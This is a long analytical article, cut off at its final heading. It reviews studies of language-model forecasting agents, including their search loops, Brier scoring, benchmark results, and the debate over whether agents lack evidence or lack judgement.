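# Can language-model agents gather the evidence that good forecasts need?

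## What a forecasting question asks of research, and how agents do it

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and uses other tools over several steps before it gives a probability that some event will happen. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) call this judgmental forecasting, in which the forecaster reasons from news, reports and experience. A statistical forecaster instead fits a model to tables of data. Until recently only people did judgmental forecasting well, and the best of them are called superforecasters. The strongest agents now score about as well as superforecasters. Researchers disagree about what keeps agents from doing better. Some think that agents miss evidence they could have found, others that agents find it but judge it badly, and others that market prices already reflect most of what an agent could find.

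*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives a typical question. As of 1 July 2026, how likely is it that the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter? The second quarter had just ended, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the estimate, would not publish it until 13 August.

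A careful researcher would first check the rule and the source that settle the question. Growth of exactly 0.6% means no, and so does a first estimate of 0.5% that the ONS later revises upwards. The researcher would then look for the latest news. The ONS also publishes monthly estimates, so April's figure would normally be out by July, along with business surveys and retail sales. After that, the researcher would look for the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Here that could be the share of all past quarters with growth above 0.6%, or the share among only those quarters that followed a strong one, and the two may differ a good deal.

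Other people have usually worked on the problem already. The Bank of England and private economists publish growth forecasts. Some experts give no number but explain why the first quarter was strong and whether the cause will last. Traders may have set a price on a prediction market, where a contract that pays £1 if the event happens and sells for 30p implies a probability of about 30%. Statistical models called "nowcasts" estimate a quarter's growth from the data available so far. Finally, the researcher should look for reasons the likely answer may be wrong, such as a one-off boost to the earlier quarter. These kinds of evidence overlap, since nowcasts use the monthly news and market prices reflect the forecasts that traders have read.

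Test designers have written parts of this list into their tests. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a language model plans up to four searches each time the researchers collect evidence: one for the settling rule and source, one for current news, one for the base rate and one for counterevidence. It can add two follow-up searches if a search service's results leave one of these needs unmet. It has no separate search for existing forecasts, expert opinion or statistical models. An agent that finds a question's market price can copy it, so Tao and colleagues hide that price, and Wang and colleagues block 14 prediction-market sites. Many of the scores quoted for agents therefore come from tests that deliberately withhold one useful source.

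### The search loop

The agent starts with the question, the criteria for settling it and an instruction to do research and give a probability. The model writes a search query, and the search tool returns a list of results with a short extract from each. The model picks some results and calls a second tool to get the full text of those pages. All of this text goes into the model's input. The model then writes a few lines about it and issues the next queries. When the budget runs out or the model has no more queries, it writes a short rationale and a probability. Engineers call this alternation of written reasoning and tool calls ReAct.

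Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, they allowed each agent up to ten rounds, with several searches and page reads possible in each. In a typical run, the agent made 10 to 20 tool calls over 5 to 6 minutes, saw 50 to 300 search extracts and read 5 to 20 pages in full. The average cost per question ranged from $0.14 for an agent built on xAI's Grok 4.20 to $0.55 for one built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

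One published run illustrates the loop. The question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike between 15 October and 31 December 2025 that lasted at least seven days. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent first restated the criteria, which excluded any strike that began before the window. It ran three searches for news of the strike, then two more, and read three Nigerian news reports. It then wrote that the answer was yes because the strike had already passed seven days. Two turns later it corrected itself, because the warning strike had started two days too early to count and the answer depended on whether the union would call a new one. The agent ran three more searches and read three more pages, then read a final page and ran two searches about an upcoming meeting of the union's executive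 council. It put the probability of yes at 72%, but no qualifying strike took place.

The agent ran ten searches and read seven pages, well within the typical range. All ten searches were for news of the current dispute. The final rationale includes a base rate, the claim that in most recent cycles the union's warning strikes had led to indefinite ones, but the agent never searched for that record. It also didn't look for anyone else's forecast or a market price. A single run proves little about agents in general, but it shows that an agent can read a fair amount and still not look for most of the kinds of evidence.

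The amount of research also differs greatly between models, even with the same tools and limit. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 100 tool calls per question. With the full set of sources available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 33 calls and read about nine pages on average per question. GPT-6 Astra made about ten calls and read four pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer than four calls and read less than one page.

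In older designs, which Alur and colleagues call non-agentic, the model writes a handful of queries at the start, a program fetches the results, and the model forecasts from them without being able to follow up a lead. Some newer systems run the whole agentic search loop several times. In the system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several agents research the question separately, and a supervising agent then looks for points on which they disagree and runs further searches to resolve them.

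### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent that gave the strike a 72% chance scored 0.72², or 0.52, on that question. FutureSearch's strongest system gave it a 30% chance and scored 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

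Suppose the real chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals q, so nobody gains by reporting a probability they do not believe. The second term is due to chance, and research cannot reduce it. Even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21 on events with a real chance of 70%. Missing the right probability by 10 percentage points on every question worsens the expected score by 0.01, which is a large difference by the standards of this field.

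The score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how much a forecaster's probabilities differ between events that happen and events that do not. Liptay and colleagues, who call discrimination "refinement", illustrate the difference with a meteorologist who never looks at a radar and forecasts London's average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

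The Brier score combines the two skills. It equals a fixed term for the question set, plus the calibration error, minus discrimination. The fixed term is the score a forecaster would get by using the overall share of yes outcomes as the probability for every question, and it was about 0.20 in the set that Liptay and colleagues used. Their Claude Opus 4.6 agent had a calibration error of 0.005 and discrimination of 0.073, for a Brier score of 0.131. Grok 4.20 was better calibrated, at 0.003, but its discrimination was only 0.039, and it came last of the four agents with a Brier score of 0.165. Research should mostly affect discrimination, because a forecaster needs evidence about a particular case to justify moving away from the average.

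Some tests report the Brier Index instead, which is 100(1 − √Brier). Higher scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The best agent in the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, which corresponds to a Brier score of about (1 − 0.584)² = 0.173. That is 31% lower than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would get.

Scores on either scale cannot be compared across question sets. Wang and colleagues had earlier assembled 300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, of which only 22% resolved yes. A forecaster who did no research and gave every question a probability equal to that share would have scored 58.4, the same as the best of eight researching agents scored on a different set.

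### The main test beds

Most of the evidence about agents' research comes from six sets of questions. Some are live tests, which use questions that are still open when the agent answers. The others are retrospective tests, which use questions whose outcome is already known and allow the agent only information from before a cutoff date. A retrospective test gives results immediately but risks leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reaches the agent.

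ForecastBench, the main live test, has two kinds of question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. FutureSearch's two Bench to the Future sets, BTF-2 and BTF-3, are retrospective. Their agents search a frozen corpus of pages captured before the outcomes. The search tool for BTF-2 sends each query to a live search engine and drops every result that is not in the corpus. FABench is Wang and colleagues' test. MarketLiquid is a set that Alur and colleagues drew from busy prediction markets, with questions about each market at five dates. In ForecastGym, the agent reads what four commercial search services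 returned while the questions were open and does no searching itself.

| Test bed | Questions | Dates | What the agent may read | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Hundreds per round; 498 in the first set with human forecasts | Since July 2024, continuing | Anything, including the market price on market questions | Forecasting Research Institute; Alur and colleagues |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | October to December 2025 | Frozen corpus of about 15 million documents | Liptay and colleagues |
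| BTF-3 | 2,386 (2,015 yes-or-no, 371 numeric) | Asked as of late April and May 2026 | Frozen web corpus | FutureSearch |
| FABench | 287 | Asked as of 1 July 2026 | Archive of 20 million news pages, plus live web pages screened by date; no market sites | Wang and colleagues |
| ForecastGym | 150 | Opened 14 September 2026, followed for 14 days | Stored results of four search services; no market price | Tao and colleagues |
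| MarketLiquid | 1,610, from 322 markets | Settled 2 April to 23 May 2025 | Web search limited by date; market sites blocked | Alur and colleagues |

The mix of topics in a question set matters for research as much as its size. Half of FABench's questions are about finance and economics, where official calendars and published guidance provide much of the useful evidence. BTF-2 has many questions about regulation, government policy and diplomacy, where the useful facts are more often what a minister or union leader intends to do.

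### How agents compare with skilled people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41), and on market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, and the intervals around the scores are wide. Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. But a team of all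 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, who also took the top four individual places. Taken together, the two results seem to show that the best AI systems are about as good as the professionals, with no clear sign yet that they are better.

The leading systems in these contests tend to be specialised ones, with general models about six months behind by Alexander's reckoning. BTF-3 has no human forecasts to compare with, but it ranks recent general models on identical stored pages. FutureSearch scores the numeric questions with a generalisation of the Brier score and pools the two kinds. These are its results for June to August 2026:

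| Agent (reasoning effort) | Pooled score, with 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own combination of runs | 0.116 (0.109–0.123) | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 5 (very high) | 0.120 (0.113–0.128) | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (very high) | 0.132 (0.125–0.139) | 0.130 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 0.135 (0.129–0.141) | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.137 (0.131–0.144) | 0.139 |
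| Muse Spark 1.3 (very high) | 0.141 (0.134–0.148) | 0.136 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (very high) | 0.142 (0.135–0.149) | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.149 (0.142–0.156) | 0.146 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 (0.143–0.155) | 0.147 |

Claude Opus 5's lead over the other single models is statistically solid, but the test conditions were not equal. FutureSearch ran Opus 5 at a very high effort setting and GPT-6 Astra at a low one. Opus 5's training data also ran to May 2026, later than that of any other model on the leaderboard and close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that the training data included the outcomes and found none, but more recent data may still have helped the model search better.

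### Why a good score is weak evidence of good research

An agent can score well without finding any evidence, most simply by copying market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices supplied with the market questions and found that 442 entrants did worse than a program that ran no searches and returned those prices would have done. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly aggregate prices. It sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable.

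Background knowledge can also lead to a good forecast. Wang and colleagues had each model make a closed-book forecast, using only what it had learned in training. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.0 on the Brier Index this way and 57.5 with search. Kimi K3, an open model from China, scored 51.4 and 57.2. In Brier terms, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without search about 70% of its total improvement over a constant 50% forecast, while Kimi K3 achieved only about 20%. Their similar final scores therefore don't show that the two agents are equally good researchers.

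The score on a single question can reflect luck more than the quality of the forecast. If the agent in the Nigerian example had stopped when it wrote that the strike already counted, it would have answered close to 100% because it had misread the rule. If the union had then called a new strike in November, that answer would have received a nearly perfect score. A good forecast can also score badly. A forecast of 20% may be the best anyone could give on the evidence, but one time in five the event will occur and the forecaster will score 0.64.

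Averaging scores over many questions removes much of the luck, but the average still depends on both the evidence the agent found and how well it reasoned from that evidence. An agent that finds the decisive document and misjudges it can get the same score as one that reasons well from outdated news reports. Telling them apart requires examining the evidence set, meaning the documents and data the agent had in view when it gave its probability. So far, people have mostly examined the evidence sets of forecasts that went wrong. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 of their 1,417 questions, chosen from those where the agent scored worst and those where it trailed a stronger system by the most. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. Nobody reviewed the questions on which the agent did well, and Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that some of those forecasts were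 probably right for the wrong reason.

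## The view that agents mostly lack the right evidence

Some people who build forecasting agents think that the agents reason well enough but go wrong because they lack the decisive facts. In *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, a builder of tournament bots argues that the reasoning is generally fine, and that a forecast fails when a critical "fact" behind it doesn't match reality. Language models are especially prone to this problem because their training data stops before the recent events that bear on a question. A model can't work out by reasoning alone, for example, that a central bank's committee split its vote last week.

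If this view is right, search should improve forecasts a good deal. The first studies to check found that it didn't.

### The early null results and a reply

In 2024 Karger and colleagues, who built ForecastBench, found that their best language-model forecaster did not search, and that adding a search step made forecasts less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues found no evidence that internet access helped either. Alur and colleagues suspected that the searches had been poor. Most earlier systems were not agents and could not follow up a lead. Some tests also gave the model market prices, which left less for a search to add.

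To check this, Alur and colleagues ran their own forecaster on ForecastBench questions in five setups, all without the supervising agent and the final statistical correction. They used two commercial search services, labeled Search-A and Search-B. Without search, the Brier score was 0.1230. Three fixed queries to Search-B barely improved it, to 0.1217, which fits the 2024 findings. When the agent directed its own searches on Search-B, the score fell to 0.1182. Search-A did better both ways, with 0.1174 for fixed queries and 0.1140 for agent-directed search.

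The better service therefore improved the score by about 0.004 and agent-directed search by about 0.003, and the two gains were additive. Alur and colleagues think that Search-A did better because it answers a question directly, while Search-B returns web pages of mostly irrelevant text. The best-scoring agent could also search Bridgewater's own news collection, which may account for some of its lead. The total improvement over no search, 0.009, is about how much a forecaster's score worsens when every forecast is nine or ten percentage points from the right probability.

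These questions had already settled, so leakage was possible. Alur and colleagues estimated that it affected 1.65% of search results. The score changed by less than 0.001 when they dropped every response that their checking program flagged.

They also ran a live test on 64 markets that closed within days in August 2025. The agent scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The agent's default model, OpenAI's o3, had training data more than a year old and seems to have answered confidently from outdated information. Fresh news matters most in markets that close soon, so the gap will usually be smaller than this, and 64 markets is a small sample. On 1,750 markets that were still open, search also brought the agent's forecasts closer to the market price.

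### Eight newer models with and without search

In the broadest test of search on recent models, Wang and colleagues had eight models answer FABench's 287 questions in four settings. The first was closed-book. In the second, the models could search only an archive of news pages and old Wikipedia versions, all from before the cutoff date. In the third, they could search only the live web, and a separate model read each page and withheld any that contained information from after that date or that it could not date. In the fourth, they could search both. The table gives scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

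| Model | Closed-book | Archive | Screened web | Both | Gain with both | Pages read per question with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
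| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Search helped every model in every setting, by 3.4 points on average when the models had both sources. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score, for example, fell from about 0.209 to 0.173. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the gain, and since all its pages predate the cutoff, leakage can't explain that part.

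Wang and colleagues also scored each question separately, averaging over the eight models. With search, the average score went from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. One of the 41 asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. The bank had held its rate for a long time, and without tools the models put the chance of another hold at 60% to 83%. With search they found the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and reports of rising inflation. Every model then lowered its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised its rate. This fits the missing-evidence view, because the models judged the evidence well once they had it.

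Models that read more also tended to improve more. Across the eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between pages read and improvement, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between closed-book accuracy and improvement was only 0.24, so how much a model reads seems to matter more to its gain than the knowledge it starts with.

But eight models with one run each provide only weak evidence, and some details of the same study suggest otherwise. Qwen3.8-27B read nearly as many pages as GPT-6 Astra but gained little more than half as much. When GPT-6 Astra had only the archive, it opened less than one page for every two questions, relying mostly on the short extracts in its search results, and still gained 3.2 points. With both sources, it read about ten times as many pages and gained 4.1. GLM 5.3 shows the same pattern. The first few searches seem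 to bring most of the benefit. Models that read a lot may also be better at using what they read, so a proper test would vary the reading limit for a single model.

No model scored clearly better with both the archive and the web than with one of them. Wang and colleagues compared the archive, web and combined runs question by question. The combined run was best about a third of the time, in the middle about a third and worst about a third, which is roughly what would happen if combining the sources added no information. Each source may already hold most of what the other has, or agents may fail to use the extra material. The second possibility would favour the view that judgement is the problem.

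### Where search helps and where it doesn't

The gains differ a lot by subject. These are the average improvements over closed-book forecasts across the eight models, in Brier Index points:

| Domain | Questions | Archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 27 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Culture | 16 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Weather | 13 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Finance | 77 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Health | 24 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
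| Economy | 65 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Sports | 17 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 |

Most of these groups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Questions about technology, health and culture are often about whether a planned event, such as a model release, a drug approval or a film opening, will happen on time. The best information is on company, regulator and industry pages, many of which are missing from a news archive. News outlets cover company results and economic statistics thoroughly, so the archive is enough for finance and economics. Wang and colleagues suggest that in geopolitics, most of what people publish before an event is commentary and competing predictions. An agent can read plenty of it without learning anything decisive.

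An earlier FABench run is a further reason for caution. Wang and colleagues posed 232 questions as of 1 March 2026 and allowed at most 20 tool calls on each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the biggest gainers in the later test, scored 54.1 without tools but only 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the screened web. The agent had a smaller budget and older search tools than in the later test, and some questions ran for up to ten months, which left more time for events that no page could have reported in advance. On 300 Polymarket questions from the same month, the archive raised the scores of all three models tested by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

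### An agent that learned to search less

The main objection to the missing-evidence view is that more searching does not necessarily produce better research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions. Earlier projects of this kind gave the model news that researchers had collected beforehand. This model searched for itself during training, so training could also change how it searched.

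The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and behaviour that receives a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The model attempted each question eight times. The reward for a forecast p of an outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no) was one minus the Brier score, or 1 − (p − y)². A forecast of 50% therefore always scored 0.75, while a confident forecast scored close to 1 if right and close to 0 if wrong. An attempt that ended without a forecast scored 0.55, so even an uninformed 50% was better than no forecast. The reward did not depend on the number of searches.

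After training, the model's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Its calibration error, measured as an average gap in probability, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also gave a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%. Afifi and colleagues conclude that the model learned when not to search, because it repeated itself less after a search returned nothing.

The results don't show that training made the model a better researcher. The search tool allowed only three searches per question. If that limit held throughout, an average of 3.8 attempts means that the untrained model kept attempting searches beyond the limit, and dropping those attempts would lose no evidence. Training also improved calibration when Afifi and colleagues switched search off, from 0.170 to 0.103, a larger proportional gain than with search. The model may simply have learned to give less extreme probabilities,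 because this reward heavily penalizes unjustified confidence.

The main claim is that the trained model beat every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). That lead is almost certainly noise. For it to be statistically significant on that many questions, the two models' scores would have to differ by less than about 0.02 on a typical question, and moving a single forecast from 50% to 55% changes its score by about 0.05. More importantly, a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.250 and beaten all the models. Market prices scored 0.189, so the outcomes were partly predictable, and the agents failed to predict them. Afifi and colleagues report the widest lead on 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, but there the trained model scored 0.274 and Claude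 Opus 4.5 scored 0.281, both worse than on the full set.

Two published runs suggest why the scores were so poor. In both, the model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. Two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and the leakage filter blocked the Wikipedia page it tried to open. It forecast 35% when the market was at 11%, and no meeting took place. The trained model, in a run from a related experiment, wrote queries about Trump's 2024 campaign and had two pages blocked. Its last search happened to return an April 2026 article reporting that the two countries were negotiating. The model raised its forecast from 8% to 75%, then lowered it to 20% after it read a summary of the article and inferred that the talks were going through mediators.

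The second run shows why an agent may lack the right evidence. An agent with outdated knowledge writes outdated queries, so it may not find the news that would correct it. Both agents had very little to read, so the test can't show whether searching less is good practice when the tools work. Afifi and colleagues also cite a result that favours the missing-evidence view. Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions, and it improved by 7 points on a Metaculus score when it had research material and by 3 points when it had none.

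### Whether to search the news at all

For some questions the right evidence is a table of past figures, which a news search may never turn up. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared several simple methods on ForecastBench questions. One method looked at how often a data series had risen over past periods of the same length and based its probability mainly on that share. Another ran four searches over stored evidence, for the base rate, recent evidence, the criteria for settling the question, and counterevidence. A third imitated the design of Alur and colleagues, with five forecasters and a supervisor. All the methods used fixed rules instead of a language model, and none searched the live web, so the study compares kinds of evidence and provides little information about how skilled agents are.

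Across 16 question sets from March to December 2025, the method based on past figures averaged a Brier score of 0.1841, the search method 0.1848 and the imitation 0.2054. Wang also built a rule that chose a method for each question based on features such as the amount of historical data available, and adjusted the rule as earlier questions settled. The rule scored 0.1839, which is no real improvement on using the past-figures method alone.

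The best method depended on where a question came from. In one of the sets, forecasts based on past figures did better on questions about armed conflict, scoring 0.111 against 0.154 for the imitation, but the imitation did slightly better on share prices and on Polymarket questions. An agent that read twenty news stories about a conflict but never looked up the monthly counts could still lack the right evidence. The missing-evidence view is more convincing as a claim that agents can miss the right kind of evidence than as a claim that they should simply search more.

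### What the better tournament bots use

Metaculus has surveyed the makers of bots in its tournaments to learn what the better bots do differently. Among the 39 makers who answered the autumn 2025 survey, the number of research sources a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). Winners used 1.75 sources on average and the others used one. In the spring 2026 survey, reported in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, that correlation was only 0.19, which could easily be chance. Bots that extracted text directly from web pages tended to score higher (0.33), and bots whose makers had worked more on reasoning than on research tended to score lower (−0.26). None of the 33 features surveyed remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many at once. Metaculus still advises bot makers to concentrate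 on research, but the survey supports this only weakly.

The choice of search service has mattered little. Metaculus compared services over three seasons and found none that was consistently better. In the spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The two best averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points per question, with very wide margins of error. The second, which used a news service called AskNews, clearly beat only three of the others, and it did not clearly beat the bot that did no research.

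That result resembles the null findings of 2024, and the cause may be similar. Metaculus's own bots generally search first and then forecast from a summary of the news, without following up. DeepSeek-R1 is also an old model. The margins of error were wide enough to hide a useful gain from search, so the test doesn't contradict FABench. The bot that won the tournament did far more research. According to its maker, it ran several services in parallel, including AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5's own search, and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't claim that the research explains the win.

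The same tournament also produced evidence against the view that agents mostly lack the right evidence. Metaculus ran eight models twice, once at the standard setting and once with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. Using the same news service, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 at the standard setting. Agents can evidently gain a lot by thinking longer about evidence from the same source.

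### What should happen if the view is right

Suppose researchers take an agent's bad forecasts, find for each one a decisive document that was public at the time, add it to the agent's evidence, and have the same model forecast again. If missing evidence is the main problem, the model should get most of those questions right. If the problem is poor judgement, many of the forecasts should still be bad. And if market prices already reflect what agents can find, the new forecasts should beat the old ones but not the market price.

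If this view is right, models should also score about alike when they all read the same evidence, because their scores would differ mainly due to what they find. FABench can't test this prediction, since each model did its own research. ForecastGym comes closer to testing it, because every model reads the same stored search results.

Finally, the view implies that agents should fail mostly on questions where a better search would have found useful evidence. In FABench, 76 of the 287 questions had average scores worse than a constant 50% forecast both with and without search. Someone could check those 76 questions for decisive pages from before 1 July 2026 that the agents never opened. If most of the questions have such a page, that would support the view. If the agents had already read the best pages available, or no decisive pages existed, better search would not have improved those forecasts.

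## The view that agents mostly lack judgement about the evidence

An agent can read the right page and still give a bad forecast. Some researchers think this is now the main problem, and that agents find most of what matters but weigh it wrongly or turn it into the wrong probability. This view fits the Metaculus runs in which all eight models scored better with more reasoning. It also fits a comparison on BTF-2. Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 0.138 from a fixed set of research summaries, and when Liptay and colleagues gave the same summaries and prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 0.129. That improvement of 0.009 is as large as the whole gain from search that Alur and colleagues measured, though on different questions.

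### Giving every model the same sources

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this view. Its live test, Prophet Arena, uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. A single search agent built on GPT-4o collects news reports on each question, and a program adds the current market prices. Every model receives the same material and does not search for more, so any difference in scores must come from what the models already know and how they reason.

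Brier scores varied widely on the 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, from 0.184 for GPT-5 to 0.303 for DeepSeek-R1. The market prices alone scored 0.187, so several models would have scored better by copying the prices they were given.

Two models can draw different conclusions from the same reports, as they did for a football match in June 2025. Kalshi traders gave Real Madrid a 74% chance of beating the Saudi club Al Hilal. According to the reports, Madrid had a new coach and a star forward with a fever, and Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. GPT-4o gave more weight to Madrid's problems and lowered the chance of a Madrid win to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more weight to Al Hilal's injury and raised it to 79%.

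To find out where the models' reasoning differed, Yang and colleagues asked each model to explain its forecasts for 100 of the events. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the explanations on five points, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The table shows average grades for some of the models, with their Brier scores on the full set of events.

| Model | Using sources | Extracting evidence | Combining evidence | Matching forecast to reasoning | Recognising uncertainty | Brier score |
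|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.90 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

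GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same grade for extracting evidence and nearly the same for using sources, but GPT-5 scored almost a full point higher for combining evidence. Yang and colleagues conclude that once a model is competent at finding and extracting evidence, further progress depends mainly on better reasoning. They advise builders to work on reasoning rather than marginal improvements in retrieval.

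The experiment can't support the advice about retrieval, because every model had the same reports and the comparison therefore doesn't measure what better reports would have added. The grade for using sources measures only how well a model used the reports it received. Another test by Yang and colleagues suggests that search had plenty of room to improve. They let models search for the outcomes of 100 past events, all of which were public by then. Search helped on some events, but it often made answers less accurate on the events that the models remembered worst. The researchers suspect that the pages contained several similar figures and dates and that the models confused them, which would be partly a failure of judgement too.

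The grades are fairly reliable. Human raters scored 170 of the explanations without seeing the model's grades, and their scores differed from the model's by about 0.4 points on average. But higher grades went with only slightly better forecasts. GPT-5's grade for combining evidence rose from 3.26 with minimal reasoning to 4.14 with high reasoning, while its Brier score improved by 0.004, which is within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had better overall grades than Grok 4 but a worse Brier score. Models asked to lay out their reasoning for grading were also about as accurate as they were with the ordinary prompt. The grades may therefore measure how well a model explains a forecast more than how well it makes one. The wide spread of scores on identical sources is better evidence that agents mostly lack judgement.

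### Expert review of the worst forecasts

Human experts are the obvious alternative to a model as grader, but an expert who knows the outcome can easily find something that the agent "should" have noticed. Liptay and colleagues took several steps to limit this hindsight bias when they had expert forecasters review the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's work on BTF-2.

Liptay and colleagues selected the roughly 5% of questions where the agent scored worst, and about another 5% where FutureSearch's strongest system beat it by the most. That system didn't know the outcomes either, so where it did much better, a better forecast had probably been possible at the time. For each of these 130 questions, experts decided whether the agent had made a significant error that an expert human would be unlikely to make. Liptay and colleagues also ran the agent a second time and kept only the errors that it repeated.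 The agent was given no advice on forecasting and its answers were not averages of several runs, so the errors were likely to be the model's own.

The experts found significant reasoning errors on only 24 of the 130 questions, and they judged most of the forecasts to be of high quality. This is less surprising given that a search for the worst scores also picks up many good forecasts that were unlucky. The rule about repeated errors also excluded any mistake that the agent made only some of the time. The count of 24 therefore covers only clear, repeatable errors, and we can learn little from it about how many of the other bad forecasts were due to chance and how many to missing evidence.

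Three kinds of error were faults of forecasting technique. Sometimes the agent explained why the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, then also lowered the probability of milder versions that would have counted. Sometimes it relied on a base rate even though something had disrupted the process behind it. Sometimes it reasoned its way to a very good forecast, then replaced it with a more cautious one.

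The other errors were about people and institutions. The agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had said they would, or it failed to understand what they most wanted. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may have stood out partly because BTF-2 emphasizes policy and diplomacy.

### The strike that didn't happen

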